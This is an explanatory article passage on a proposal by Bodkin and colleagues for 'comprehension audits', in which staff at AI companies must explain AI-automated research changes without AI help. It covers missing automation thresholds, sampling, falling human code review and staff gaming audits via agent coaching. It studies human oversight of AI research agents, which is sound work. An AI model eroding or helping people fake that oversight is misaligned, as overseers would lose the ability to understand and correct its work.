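Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had proposed levels at which its published metrics on automated research would trigger limits. Anthropic does have a threshold for the overall pace of progress. But neither company has announced what it would do if the share of research led by Claude rose from 26% to 80%, or if OpenAI's agents ran for 20 workdays per researcher each day.

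Choosing a limit is difficult because nobody knows which value is dangerous. In a survey of 25 AI researchers that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one respondent warned that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to prevent. The danger depends on whether people at the company understand what the agents do, so 80% automation could be safe at one company and 40% reckless at another.

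Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose testing understanding directly through a *comprehension audit*. An independent auditor picks a piece of finished research, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and the people responsible must explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. They must thoroughly understand its design and how the code behaves, and know the results well. The auditor doesn't expect them to explain why the model itself behaves as it does, because often nobody can.

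If the group fails, it has to stop developing that piece of work until it has fixed the problem, and the company can't release anything that depends on the work in the meantime. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its permission to release and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. Sampling reduces the work of auditing. If an auditor examines 20 of a company's 400 major changes in a quarter, and staff don't properly understand 40 of the 400, the sample has about an 88% chance of including at least one of those 40.

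Some evidence suggests that the problem is real. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

Staff could also game comprehension audits. They might have an agent coach them the night before so that they could explain a change they had approved without question. Short notice would make this harder. Auditors also have to understand the work well enough to recognise a bad answer, and AI companies already employ most people who do.
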